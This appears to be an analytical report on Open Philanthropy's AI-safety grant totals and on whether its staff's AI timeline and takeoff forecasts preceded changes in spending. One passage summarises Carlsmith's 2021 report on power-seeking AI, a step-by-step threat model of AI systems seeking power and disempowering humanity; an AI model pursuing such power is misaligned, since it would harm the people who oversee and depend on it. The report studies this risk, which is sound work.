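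|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 11.1 | Ten grants with the AI label, July to October | Good Ventures | Dates, and probably missing grants |
| 2024 | 46 | Technical AI safety | Coefficient Giving, March 2026 | Starting point |
| 2024 | about 50 | Technical AI safety | Berger, March 2025 | Probably rounding |
| 2024 | 168 | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | Coefficient Giving, September 2026 | Scope, which adds $122 million |
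| 2025 | 157 | Technical AI safety | Coefficient Giving, March 2026 | Starting point |
| 2025 | 351 | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | Coefficient Giving, September 2026 | Scope, which adds $194 million |
| 2025 | about 400 | Published grants of two funds | Fund pages, summer 2026 | Partly scope, perhaps; about $49 million unexplained |

The 2024 counts differ almost entirely because they cover different sets of grants. A total for everything under the AI label would fall between the highest and lowest counts. Using $46 million for technical AI safety instead of roughly $50 million gives a minimum of about $51 million for that total. In 2025, Open Philanthropy reported that its total had passed $450 million, about $114 million more than McAleese's. That increase covers all of 2024 and the part of 2025 before the statement, which suggests that grants under the AI label came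 to less than about $115 million in 2024. This maximum is rough because both totals are rough.

Thomas Barnes also counted only technical grants, in October 2024. His count could not include the last two months of that year, and it would leave out grants to policy research centres such as CSET.

The 2025 figures are harder to reconcile because the public listing is larger than the organisation's own total of $351 million. Unpublished grants can't explain this, since adding them would widen the gap. The listing may include AI policy grants, which the description of the $351 million doesn't mention, or work that Coefficient Giving doesn't class as AI safety. A large grant could also fall in different years in the two counts if they use different award dates. None of these explanations is confirmed.

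The grant counts don't agree either. Coefficient Giving reported more than 200 grants for technical AI safety alone, but the listing had only 226 for all AI work in both funds. That would leave at most about 25 for policy, security and fieldbuilding, which is implausibly few. Either the listing leaves out some of the technical grants or it combines several into one entry, as the older database did.

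Delays in publication caused a larger error in another count. In November 2025, Jacco Rubens's *Historical EA funding data* (2025) combined the databases of Open Philanthropy, GiveWell and other funders, removed duplicate grants, and converted everything to 2025 dollars. Because the year wasn't over, Rubens estimated how complete each funder's records were and scaled up the totals to compensate. The results suggested that giving in effective altruism had fallen steadily since 2022.

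A reader then pointed out that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. Rubens replaced the figures for 2024 and 2025 with higher ones that allowed for grants the organisation hadn't yet published or never would. With these figures and some additional funders included, the data no longer supported a decline. The corrected figures are a better guide to 2024 and 2025, but Rubens warned that they were "really not comparable with earlier years", since the earlier totals include only published grants.

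This problem affects any update to the yearly series. A database count made soon after the end of a year will be too low, and a series that switches to the organisation's own totals will jump partly because of the switch. *EA Grants Database* (Foerster, 2026) introduced a website that gathers the major funders' published records and that a script can update in seconds. The website makes it quicker to total the grants, but it relies entirely on what funders publish, so it has the same gaps.

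### The projection for 2026

The projection of more than $1 billion for AI in 2026 is much higher than Coefficient Giving had expected six months earlier. In its March letter, the organisation warned that AI giving might not "increase dramatically in 2026", because staff might concentrate on starting new organisations that could absorb more money later. By September it expected its total to be about three times that of 2025.

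Large grants with long terms account for much of the projected total. The September post lists three grants that come to nearly $300 million: $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving; more than $70 million for Redwood over two years; and $68 million for Epoch over three. If the Redwood and Epoch grants were spread evenly over their terms, only about $58 million of their $138 million would fall in 2026. The amount grantees can spend this year has therefore risen less than commitments have, as it did after the first CSET grant.

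The projection is also hard to reconcile with another figure from the same week. TNW reported on 4 September, citing Berger's interview with the news site Semafor, that Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026. About half of that was for global health charities recommended by GiveWell. Adding more than $1 billion for AI and $150 million for biosecurity would take the total past $2 billion, before any money for farm animals or other causes. Berger may have rounded down, or he may have counted money due to be paid out during the year while the September post counted all the money promised.

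The organisation's global health giving shows how much those two measures can differ. Coefficient Giving committed $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026. By 30 November it had funded 30 of the recommended grants, worth $373.4 million, according to Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*. That was about 37% of the commitment, with a month of the year left. Reid's announcement doesn't update the AI projection, which may be firmer than the global health commitment was, because the September post illustrates it mainly with grants that staff had already approved or recommended. A database count for 2026 could still come out well below $1 billion.

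## Which forecast reports were published, and when?

Open Philanthropy's staff published their long forecast reports between June 2020 and January 2023. The organisation published its first AI forecast in May 2016, before every large AI grant in the yearly totals. A later report could change spending most if its findings differed from that first forecast.

### The forecast of May 2016

In his 2016 forecast post, Karnofsky wrote that he was fairly confident a thorough investigation would put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, and highly confident it would put the chance at 1% or more. Both figures are minimums, so the post is consistent with a higher estimate, such as 30%.

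Karnofsky found little useful evidence in surveys and trends. In one survey, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked AI researchers for the year by which they saw a 10% chance of AI that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. Karnofsky thought the answers were mostly off the cuff, and that people who answer such surveys may be unusually enthusiastic about AI. He also looked at estimates of when affordable computers would match the processing power of the human brain. He thought they might have done so already, but that these estimates revealed little about when AI would have the brain's abilities.

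Karnofsky gave more weight to long technical discussions with three friends who did AI research: Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. He acknowledged that three junior researchers weren't a representative sample. He also wrote that his view came from many undocumented conversations, so he didn't expect the post to be very convincing on this point.

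In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky explained why a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years was enough to act on. Philanthropy often works slowly, through the gradual growth of organisations and research fields, so he regarded twenty years as an urgent deadline for a funder. He had previously doubted that early safety research would be useful, because the AI systems of the distant future might be nothing like today's. The forecast weakened that objection, though he still thought transformative AI could easily be more than a hundred years away.

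### Economic growth and the human brain

Roodman (2020) published the post *Modeling the Human Trajectory* on 15 June 2020, with a draft of the technical paper. He asked what the economic history of the past 12,000 years suggests about the future. His data run from 10,000 BCE, when the world economy produced about $1.6 billion a year in 1990 dollars, to 2019, when it produced $73.6 trillion. The economy generally grew faster as it got bigger.

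Roodman explained this with an example. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If every input doubles over a generation, output quadruples, because twice as much labour and capital works with technology that is twice as good. People then reinvest the larger output, which triples every input in the next generation and multiplies output by nine, to 36. Growth keeps accelerating as long as some output goes into better technology.

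Roodman fitted a model with random shocks to the historical data and ran it forward from 2019. Output in this kind of model reaches infinity at a definite date, and the median date was 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years on either side. Roodman didn't think this would literally happen, so 2047 is not an estimate of when transformative AI will arrive. The model also fitted two periods badly: growth was faster in the nineteenth century than earlier history implied, and slower after 1990. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, the boom turned into a collapse. He concluded that the long-run path of the economy is unstable, and that AI is the most plausible cause of another explosion in growth.

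Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy with a background in philosophy, studied how much computing power would be enough to match the human brain. His unit was the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on two numbers. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, described four methods:

- Count the signals that pass between brain cells and estimate the FLOP needed to reproduce their effects.
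- Take a part of the brain that computers can already imitate, such as part of the visual system, and scale up to the whole brain.
- Use the brain's energy supply and the physical minimum energy for computing to set an upper limit.
- Use the amount of communication within the brain as a clue to how much computing it does.

Carlsmith put most weight on counting the brain's signals. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each probably carries between 0.1 and 1 signals a second. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, a computer would need between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP a second to match the brain's abilities. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed.

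In 2020 a graphics processor that cost about $10,000 could do up to 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, so ten of them would reach 10¹⁵. AI was not necessarily close to matching people, because someone would still have to create the software. Developers now create it mainly by training, which takes far more computation than running the finished system. Carlsmith left the question of how much computation training would need to his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who used his estimates in her own report.

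### Cotra's timeline report

Cotra released *Draft report on AI timelines* on 18 September 2020, a week after Carlsmith's full report. In it, she asked when someone would be able to afford to train a transformative AI system. She shared the report as a folder of documents with a Python model, and warned that many of the numbers were still changing. She also asked readers not to spread its main graphs widely, because the conclusions didn't yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view" and the report might contain errors.

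In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview about the report, she discussed using the date when training becomes affordable to estimate when AI would arrive. AI could arrive later if developers lacked the right data or engineering skills, or earlier if they found a much cheaper method.

She first estimated how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020. Nobody had trained such a system, so she compared it with things in nature that produced intelligence, which she called biological anchors. In three of the anchors, developers train a neural network about as powerful as a brain. These three anchors differ in their "horizon", which is how long the network must work before anyone can tell whether it did well.

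| Anchor | What the training resembles | Median FLOP, 2020 methods | Years for the requirement to halve | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's computation while growing up | 10²⁸ | 3.5 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training a brain-sized network on short tasks | 10³¹ | 3 | 20% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 3 | 10% |
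| Medium horizon | Training a brain-sized network on longer tasks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Training a brain-sized network on very long tasks | 10³⁸ | 2 | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation of all animal brains since the first nerve cells | 10⁴¹ | 2 | 10% |

The highest median is ten trillion times the lowest. The weights add up to 90%, and Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

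Cotra then reduced these requirements over time, because researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train AI. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown had found that the computation needed to reach a fixed score on an image-recognition test fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress, with halving times of two to three and a half years. She reasoned that many researchers work directly on standard tests, but nobody could yet work directly on reducing the computation needed to train transformative AI. She also capped the total improvement, with limits ranging from about 100-fold for the lifetime anchor to about 100,000-fold for the evolution anchor.

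Third, Cotra estimated how much computation a developer could buy. She assumed the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years. She also assumed spending on the largest training run would reach about $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years until it reached 1% of the American economy.

She then combined the anchors for each year:

chance by year t = sum over all anchors of [weight × chance that the FLOP needed in year t are no more than the FLOP affordable in year t]

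*Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists Cotra's best guess as an 18% chance of transformative AI by 2036, 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. More cautious inputs gave 2% by 2036 and a median of 2090, and more aggressive ones gave 45% by 2036 and a median of 2040. Cotra later described her 2020 result in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* as roughly 15% by 2036 with a median of about 2050, which was close to her overall view at the time.

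In *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, a review from April 2020, David Roodman objected to how she combined the anchors. He argued that the frameworks contradict one another although they all try to measure the same thing. When two people measure the same quantity with some error, the usual method is to multiply their probability curves rather than average them. With two bell curves, the combined estimate is an average of the two centres, weighted towards the narrower curve, and it can fall in a gap that both people thought unlikely. Roodman preferred a single two-level model, in which training each network resembles an animal's learning and searching for better designs resembles evolution.

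Several readers replied that the anchors are competing guesses about what the first transformative AI will look like. This seems right for the three horizon anchors, because at most one of them can describe that system, so it is natural to give each a probability. Roodman's objection is stronger for the lifetime and evolution anchors, which are both attempts to use biology to estimate how hard it is to produce intelligence.

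Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who admired the framework, thought the estimates of required computation were much too high. He recalls changing the inputs and getting a median of about 2030. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, distrusted the method because of this flexibility. He argued that if the same framework can produce 2030 or 2050, people may be choosing inputs that match what they already believe. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions.

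Scott Alexander later wrote in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that Cotra had been right about the importance of scaling up training, but that a date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible. Grantmakers who read the draft in 2020 could still see clearly which assumptions would justify an earlier date.

### Three reports from 2021

Tom Davidson's report on "semi-informative priors" and its summary are dated 25 March 2021 in Open Philanthropy's *Research & Updates*. Taking almost the opposite approach to Cotra, Davidson asked what chance of AGI a person should assign knowing little more than how long people have been trying to build it.

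He started from Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for the chance that something will happen when it has never happened before. If n years of attempts have all failed, and p is the chance that one would have given to success in the very first year, then:

chance of success in the next m years = m / (n + m + 1/p − 1)

AI research became a field in 1956, so 64 years had passed without AGI by the end of 2020, and 16 remained until the end of 2036. Laplace's original rule sets p at one half, which gives a 16/81 chance of AGI by the end of 2036, or about 20%. Davidson thought this p was far too high, because it assumes that researchers in 1956 had an even chance of building AGI within a year. With p at 1 in 300, the chance is 16/379, or about 4%. He also counted attempts by the amount of research or computing instead of by years. This raises the estimate, because both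 were growing quickly and each year from 2020 to 2036 would contain many more attempts than an average past year. His central estimate was 8% by 2036 and about 20% by 2100.

Davidson deliberately ignored how capable AI systems had become, so his result is best used as a starting point and adjusted up or down based on evidence about AI progress.

In June 2021 Davidson published a report on whether AI could cause "explosive growth", which he defined as world output growing by more than 30% a year. Open Philanthropy lists one page dated 17 June and another dated 25 June. Davidson built on the economic theory that Roodman had used. In the past, a richer economy could support more people, who produced more ideas, which made the economy richer still. Since the late nineteenth century, people in richer countries have tended to have fewer children, which broke this cycle. AI that could replace workers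 might restore it, because owners can build more machines when output rises. Davidson thought explosive growth by 2100 was possible but far from certain, since a few tasks that machines couldn't do might hold back everything else. Like Roodman, he estimated the effects of powerful AI, not when it would arrive.

Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, from April 2021, asked whether AI systems might take control from people permanently by 2070. He divided the question into six steps and estimated the probability of each one, assuming that the steps before it had already happened:

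| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that can plan and act in the world at an advanced level | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making something unsafe that people still want to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that cause very great damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until people lose nearly all their power | 40% |
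| The outcome is an existential catastrophe, one that permanently ruins humanity's future | 95% |

The probabilities multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in 2022. His first step is a timeline estimate for 2070. The rest of the report deals with how dangerous AI would be, which could raise the priority of AI grants even if the expected date stayed the same.

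### Cotra's revision in 2022

On 2 August 2022, Cotra published a revision of her timelines. She gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her median was about 2040, ten years earlier than in 2020.

She described the change for 2036, from 15% to 35%, as a likelihood ratio of about three. The odds, meaning the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, rose from 0.18 to 0.54. She had come to think that a lower standard would be enough, such as AI that could do much of the work of AI research. She also thought that training on short tasks might work better than she had assumed, and that early AI products would bring in money for larger training runs. AI progress had continued without any clear sign that scaling up was failing.

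Some readers who commented on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* thought that AI methods were improving much faster than her original report assumed. Others thought that developers might run out of text to train on. Her report implied that a typical transformative system would need about 22 trillion pieces of training data, and one estimate put the public supply of text at 3.2 trillion. Another reader noted that she hadn't modelled outside events that could interrupt AI research, and argued that regulation could delay transformative AI by decades.

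### Davidson's takeoff report

Davidson released *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* on 23 January 2023. Cotra's model ends when transformative AI becomes affordable to train, and Davidson modelled the years just before that, when AI could already do a large share of people's work but not all.

He first estimated how much computation it would take to train AI that could do every cognitive task. His best guess was 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 methods, which lies between the medians for Cotra's medium-horizon and long-horizon anchors. He then estimated how much less would be enough for AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks. His best guess was 10,000 times less, or 10³² FLOP. He considered how AI performance improves with the size of a training run, and how abilities vary with brain size among animals and people. None of this evidence directly measures the gap, which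 is one of the most uncertain inputs in the model.

The next question was how quickly developers would cross the gap. Each year they can spend more on training, buy cheaper chips and use more efficient methods. Davidson combined the three into "effective" computation, which counts a twofold improvement in methods the same as a twofold increase in FLOP. The length of the takeoff is then:

years of takeoff = size of the gap in powers of ten / powers of ten gained per year

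A gap of 10,000 is four powers of ten, so the takeoff would last four years if effective computation grew tenfold every year, or about three years if it grew about twentyfold.

Davidson then added a feedback effect, the main difference from Cotra's 2020 model. AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks can also do some of the work of designing chips and improving training methods, which speeds up progress towards AI that can do more of this work. AI also makes the economy larger, which leaves more money for training. Progress therefore accelerates during the takeoff, and full automation arrives sooner than it would without help from AI.

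His median estimate for the takeoff was about three years, with roughly a 25% chance that it would take less than one year and a 20% chance that it would take more than ten. These figures describe what AI could do, and companies might take much longer to put it to use because they have to reorganise their work, satisfy regulators and win customers' trust.

The framework's main weakness is its assumption that enough computation will eventually automate any cognitive task. If a few parts of AI research still needed people, or if experiments couldn't run any faster, these bottlenecks would limit the speed of the whole process, making the feedback weaker and the takeoff longer. The assumed size of the gap matters just as much. At the same average rate of progress, a gap of two powers of ten would halve the length of the takeoff, and a gap of eight would double it.

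The report's main finding for funders was that they could expect about three years between AI automating a fifth of cognitive work and full automation. A typical large research grant lasts about that long, so a funder who waited for the first milestone could probably make only one round of long grants before the second.

### When staff could first have used the findings

People inside Open Philanthropy could often have learned what a report would conclude long before it was published. In the table, a dash marks an unconfirmed date.

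| Report or forecast | Work under way | Draft known to exist | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's forecast | 2015 | — | 6 May 2016 |
| Roodman on growth | — | — | 15 June 2020 |
| Carlsmith on the brain | by September 2019 | — | 8 September 2020 (summary), 11 September (report) |
| Cotra on timelines | about May 2019 | by April 2020 | 18 September 2020 |
| Davidson on semi-informative priors | — | — | 25 March 2021 |
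| Carlsmith on power-seeking AI | — | — | April 2021 |
| Davidson on explosive growth | — | — | 17 and 25 June 2021 |
| Cotra's revision | — | — | 2 August 2022 |
| Davidson on takeoff | — | — | 23 January 2023 |

Cotra's report has the most complete dates. She worked on it mainly from about May 2019 to July 2020 and posted it in September 2020, after an internal review. That was about 16 months after she started. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* dates Open Philanthropy's request for the report to 2020, but Cotra's own account is more reliable. Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020, so at least one colleague knew her approach and many of her estimates five months before the public did.

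Some people who read drafts also had influence over grants. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) thanked Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, for comments and suggestions, and Nick Beckstead, a programme officer who worked on grants for reducing catastrophic risks, for guidance throughout the project. Both could have acted on what they learned before the report was published. Cotra and Davidson also commented on the report.

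Carlsmith's project grew out of arguments by Dario Amodei, who was then advising Open Philanthropy on technical questions and had helped Karnofsky form his view in 2016. Some of the ideas in the reports had therefore circulated at the organisation for years, which makes it harder to tell when its leaders first encountered them.

Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* quotes a post from the previous year, in which the organisation described the worldview investigations programme as much harder than expected. The staff had begun with several questions about AI risk, but then limited the programme to whether there was a strong case for a reasonable likelihood of transformative AI "within the next couple of decades". Three reports on this question were already in late stages by then, probably those by Carlsmith, Cotra and Davidson. Karnofsky had made nearly the same claim about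 transformative AI in 2016.

Open Philanthropy's staff could have known a report's findings before it was published, so for the organization's own grants, the publication date is only the latest date they could have learned them. Publication mattered more to outsiders, who could then look for mistakes, and perhaps to other donors.

### The chance of transformative AI by 2036

Cotra and Davidson both gave estimates for 2036, twenty years after May 2016. In 2021, after reading the main reports, Karnofsky gave a new estimate on his blog, Cold Takes, putting the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at more than 10%. *Forecasting Transformative AI*, also on the blog, explains Cotra's method in plain language.

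| Forecast | Date | Chance by 2036 | What the forecast covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | May 2016 | at least 10% | Transformative AI |
| Cotra's model, best guess | September 2020 | 18% (2% to 45%) | Transformative AI becomes affordable to train |
| Cotra, as she later described it | September 2020 | about 15% | Transformative AI |
| Davidson, semi-informative priors | March 2021 | 8% | AGI |
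| Karnofsky | 2021 | more than 10% | Transformative AI |
| Cotra's revision | August 2022 | about 35% | Transformative AI |

Davidson's 8% is consistent with Karnofsky's 10% from 2016. If Karnofsky's 10% was spread evenly over the twenty years, the chance for the years remaining at the end of 2020 would be about 8%, since more than four years had passed without transformative AI. This assumes nothing else had been learned. AGI is also a stricter standard than transformative AI, so its probability should be somewhat lower.

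Cotra's 2020 estimate is higher, with odds about twice those of an 8% chance. But Karnofsky had written "at least", so 15% or 18% didn't contradict him. Her report was a reason to expect AI somewhat sooner for someone whose best guess had been exactly 10%, and a better argument for the same view for someone who already believed 15% or more. Karnofsky's published figure hardly changed between 2016 and 2021.

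The reports of 2020 and 2021 could still have made the organisation more confident. In 2016 Karnofsky was highly confident only that the chance was at least 1%, and he couldn't show readers most of his reasons. By mid-2021 two colleagues had used very different methods to reach figures near or above 10%. A funder might commit more money to a 10% chance that has survived careful checking than to one based on private conversations. However, Cotra's cautious inputs gave 2%, so the reports didn't rule out a chance well below 10%.

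Cotra's 2022 revision is the only one of these forecasts that clearly departs from Karnofsky's 2016 figure. It gives 35% for 2036, compared with his minimum of 10%. A funder who accepted it would have had a strong reason to spend sooner. But it was her personal estimate, and she published it in a blog post without updating the full report.

Davidson's takeoff report could have changed the organisation's view in a different way. Karnofsky's 2016 forecast does not estimate how long a takeoff would last, so there was no earlier public figure to compare with the report's three-year median.

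## Did spending rise before or after the reports?

Spending rose both before and after the reports. Open Philanthropy had committed about $114 million to AI by the end of 2019, a third of its total through 2023, and the first of its long reports came out in June 2020. The yearly total reached a new high in 2021, after three reports, and stayed level in 2022. It fell in 2023, the year of the takeoff report.

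### Totals and dates together

The confirmed grants leave gaps in 2015 to 2018 and in 2020, so a year-by-year comparison needs estimates. Other counts suggest about $25 million is missing from the period before March 2019 and about $32 million from then until the end of 2021. The table below divides the $25 million evenly across 2015 to 2018. Open Philanthropy listed $2.3 million each for the 2019 and 2020 classes of its AI fellowship, which accounts for $4.6 million of the roughly $32 million. The table puts the remaining $27.6 million in 2020. Some of it probably belongs to 2019 or 2021, so the 2020 figure is a maximum.

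| Year | Award-year total, $ million | Spread total, $ million | Reports released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 6 (estimate) | 6 (estimate) | none |
| 2016 | 6 (estimate) | 6 (estimate) | Karnofsky's forecast (May) |
| 2017 | 36 (30 confirmed) | 16 (10 confirmed) | none |
| 2018 | 6 (estimate) | 16 (10 confirmed) | none |
| 2019 | 59 | 24 | none |
| 2020 | up to 30 (2 confirmed) | up to 42 (14 confirmed) | Roodman on growth (June), Carlsmith on the brain and Cotra on timelines (September) |
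| 2021 | 72 | 48 | Davidson on semi-informative priors (March), Carlsmith on power-seeking AI (April), Davidson on explosive growth (June) |
| 2022 | 72 | 95 | Cotra's revision (August) |
| 2023 | 46 | up to 76 | Davidson on takeoff (January) |
| 2024 | 51 to 115 | 53 to 117 | none |

The spread totals for 2023 and 2024 count each new grant in full in its award year, because few of their terms are confirmed.

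As a rough check, Open Philanthropy's own count was more than 240 AI grants worth over $370 million by May 2024. The award-year totals for 2015 to 2023 add up to $335 million, which leaves about $35 million for early 2024 and any grants missing from the table. Even if none of that $35 million came from 2024, the table would be only about a tenth too low.

A year later the running total had passed $450 million, so the organisation awarded roughly $80 million in those twelve months. That is near the middle of the wide range for 2024 and makes both ends less likely.

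### Two years before and two years after

The next table compares grants in the two calendar years before each group of reports with grants in the two years after. It skips the year of release, since some of that year's grants came before the reports and some after. The exception is Davidson's takeoff report, which came out on 23 January 2023, so 2023 counts as the first year after it.

One column removes the largest confirmed grant from each year, because single grants dominate several totals. The removed grants are the largest in the earlier table of yearly totals, plus the $2.3 million fellowship class for 2020. For 2023, the column removes $6.9 million for Epoch, the largest example in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*.

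| Reports | Years compared | Award-year total, $ million | Without each year's largest grant | Spread total, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's forecast, 2016 | 2014–15 and 2017–18 | 6 → 42 | 6 → 13 | 6 → 32 |
| Roodman, Carlsmith and Cotra, 2020 | 2018–19 and 2021–22 | 65 → 145 | 10 → 91 | 40 → 143 |
| Davidson (two) and Carlsmith, 2021 | 2019–20 and 2022–23 | 89 → 118 | 32 → 97 | 66 → 171 |
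| Cotra's revision, 2022 | 2020–21 and 2023–24 | 102 → 97–161 | 61 → 85–149 | 90 → 129–193 |
| Davidson on takeoff, 2023 | 2021–22 and 2023–24 | 145 → 97–161 | 91 → 85–149 | 143 → 129–193 |

Spending rose after Karnofsky's 2016 forecast, but the programme was only a year old when he published it. He presented the forecast as part of the case for making AI a priority, so the forecast and the early grants came from the same decision.

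Spending rose most clearly after the three reports of 2020. The award-year total more than doubled, the spread total more than tripled, and the rise is steeper without the largest grants. Spending also rose no matter how the missing money is assigned to years. Even if all $25 million had fallen in 2018 and all $27.6 million in 2019, those two years would total about $112 million, well below the later total of $145 million. However, $47 million of that $145 million went to CSET, which was already Open Philanthropy's largest AI grantee before any of the three reports came out.

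After the 2021 reports, the total counted by award year rose by about a third. The true increase was probably larger, because the 2020 figure is a maximum. If the fellowship was the only AI grant of 2020, the total nearly doubled. The total with grants spread over their terms rose much more, from $66 million to as much as $171 million in 2022, but about $26 million of the 2022 figure came from earlier grants to CSET and CHAI.

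The award-year comparison for Cotra's revision depends almost entirely on the 2024 figure. If Open Philanthropy granted $80 million that year, the total rose by about 23%. If it granted the amount at the bottom of the range, the total fell slightly.

With $80 million for 2024 in both series, the award-year total fell by 13% after the takeoff report, while the spread total rose by about 10%. The two series differ because the spread total for 2023 includes about $30 million from earlier awards, so its rise is not a response to the report. These years also included OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, changes in the donors' wealth, and the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose charitable fund had been supporting AI safety, so the dates alone can't show what effect the takeoff report had.

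The fall depends on including 2023 in the comparison. If the comparison skipped that year, as it skips the other release years, it would compare 2021–22 with 2024–25. It would then show a rise of at least 44%, because the organisation committed $157 million to technical AI safety in 2025.

### When the decisions were made

Cotra's colleagues had a draft of her timeline report in April 2020. Using the draft date doesn't change the yearly comparison, because both dates fall in 2020. Dating the report from about May 2019, when she began most of the work, also changes little. The award-year total still more than doubled, from about $42 million for 2017–18 to as much as $102 million for 2020–21. But the $55 million grant to CSET came four months before she started, so no draft could have influenced it.

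The choice matters more for the takeoff report, which has no confirmed draft date. If the people who approved AI grants read a draft in 2022, the right comparison would be between 2020–21 and 2023–24. With $80 million for 2024, a difference of a few months in when they learned the findings would turn a 13% fall in spending into a 23% rise.

Award dates can also lag behind decisions. In his review of 2020, Karnofsky listed continued support for CHAI and CSET among the year's AI grants. The database has no confirmed grant to either centre in 2020, so he probably meant two grants it dates to January 2021, $11.4 million for CHAI (before a change to the amount in April 2024) and $8.0 million for CSET.

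The next review, Karnofsky and Berger's *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, has a similar mismatch. It lists a grant to MIT for research on AI trends as one of the major AI grants of 2021, but the database dates the grant to March 2022.

Counting each of these grants in the year of the review that mentions it moves about $19 million from 2021 to 2020 and $13.3 million from 2022 to 2021. The totals become up to $49 million for 2020, $66 million for 2021 and $59 million for 2022. Spending still rises after the 2020 reports, from $65 million to $125 million, but by less than before. The rise after the 2021 reports may disappear, because the total goes from as much as $108 million to $105 million.

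Cotra published her revision on 2 August 2022. The database gives award dates by month, and those for 2022 are complete enough to compare spending in the months before and after.

| 2022 | Grants | Total, $ million | Average per month, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to July | 24 | 47.7 | 6.8 |
| August to December | 23 | 24.6 | 4.9 |

After the revision, Open Philanthropy made grants more often but gave out less money per month. The largest grant in those months, $10.7 million for Redwood Research, is dated August, so staff must have begun work on it before the revision appeared. Without that grant, the average for August to December is $2.8 million a month. Five months is a short window, since vetting a large grant can take months, and Cotra's colleagues may have known her new views well before August.

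### Renewals, additions and first grants

A grant's purpose is a better guide to why it was made than that year's total spending. A funder that has supported a research centre for several years must decide whether to renew when the money runs out, regardless of what the funder's own staff have just published, so a renewal soon after a report is weak evidence that the report caused it. A first grant to a new organisation is more likely to reflect a change in priorities, though it also depends on someone founding the organisation and applying for funding.

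The table sorts the confirmed AI grants of $4 million or more from 2021 to 2023. They come to $127.1 million, about two-thirds of the AI total for those years. An addition is money given to an existing grantee while an earlier grant was still running, or within about a year of it.

| Date | Grantee | Amount, $ million | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | CHAI | 11.4 | Scheduled renewal |
| January 2021 | CSET | 8.0 | Addition |
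| August 2021 | CSET | 38.9 | Addition |
| Late 2021 | Redwood Research | 9.4 | First grant |
| March 2022 | MIT | 13.3 | Unclear, probably a later grant |
| April 2022 | Alignment projects | 14.5 | Unclear, several recipients |
| July 2022 | Center for a New American Security | 4.8 | Unclear |
| August 2022 | Redwood Research | 10.7 | Addition |
| November 2022 | Center for AI Safety | 5.2 | First grant |
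| April 2023 | Epoch | 6.9 | Addition |
| April 2023 | Center for AI Safety | 4.0 | Addition |

Additions account for $68.5 million, more than half of the money. First grants make up $14.6 million and the CHAI renewal $11.4 million. The remaining $32.6 million is hard to classify, but even if all of it went to new grantees, first grants would be only 37% of the total.

CHAI received its first grant in August 2016 and its five-year grant in January 2021, about four and a half years later, which is roughly when a research centre with long-term support would need new funding. The AI fellowship is a smaller example of scheduled support. Open Philanthropy funded a new class every year from 2018 to 2022. Its spending fell from $2.3 million for the 2020 class to $1.0 million for the 2021 class, then rose to $1.8 million for the 2022 class. The fellowship began before the long reports came out and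 didn't grow after them.

The $38.9 million for CSET is harder to interpret. CSET's original grant was meant to last until the end of 2023, so Open Philanthropy did not need to renew it in August 2021. It chose to expand its support then, two months after Davidson's report on explosive growth. The forecasts could have contributed to that choice, since an earlier date for transformative AI makes policy advice more urgent. But the forecasts wouldn't explain why the money went to a security think tank instead of to technical research, and a successful first two years at CSET would be an equally good reason for the grant.

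The grants to Redwood are the most likely to have been a response to the reports, because the first came in late 2021, after six reports had appeared. Karnofsky and Berger described the money as support for AI alignment research. Less than a year later, Redwood received a further, larger sum. The Center for AI Safety received its first $5.2 million in November 2022 and $4.0 million in April 2023, but Open Philanthropy later gave it a final "exit grant" of $1.9 million to cover about a year of operations. Support for the center rose and fell within a few years, although staff forecasts had moved towards earlier dates.

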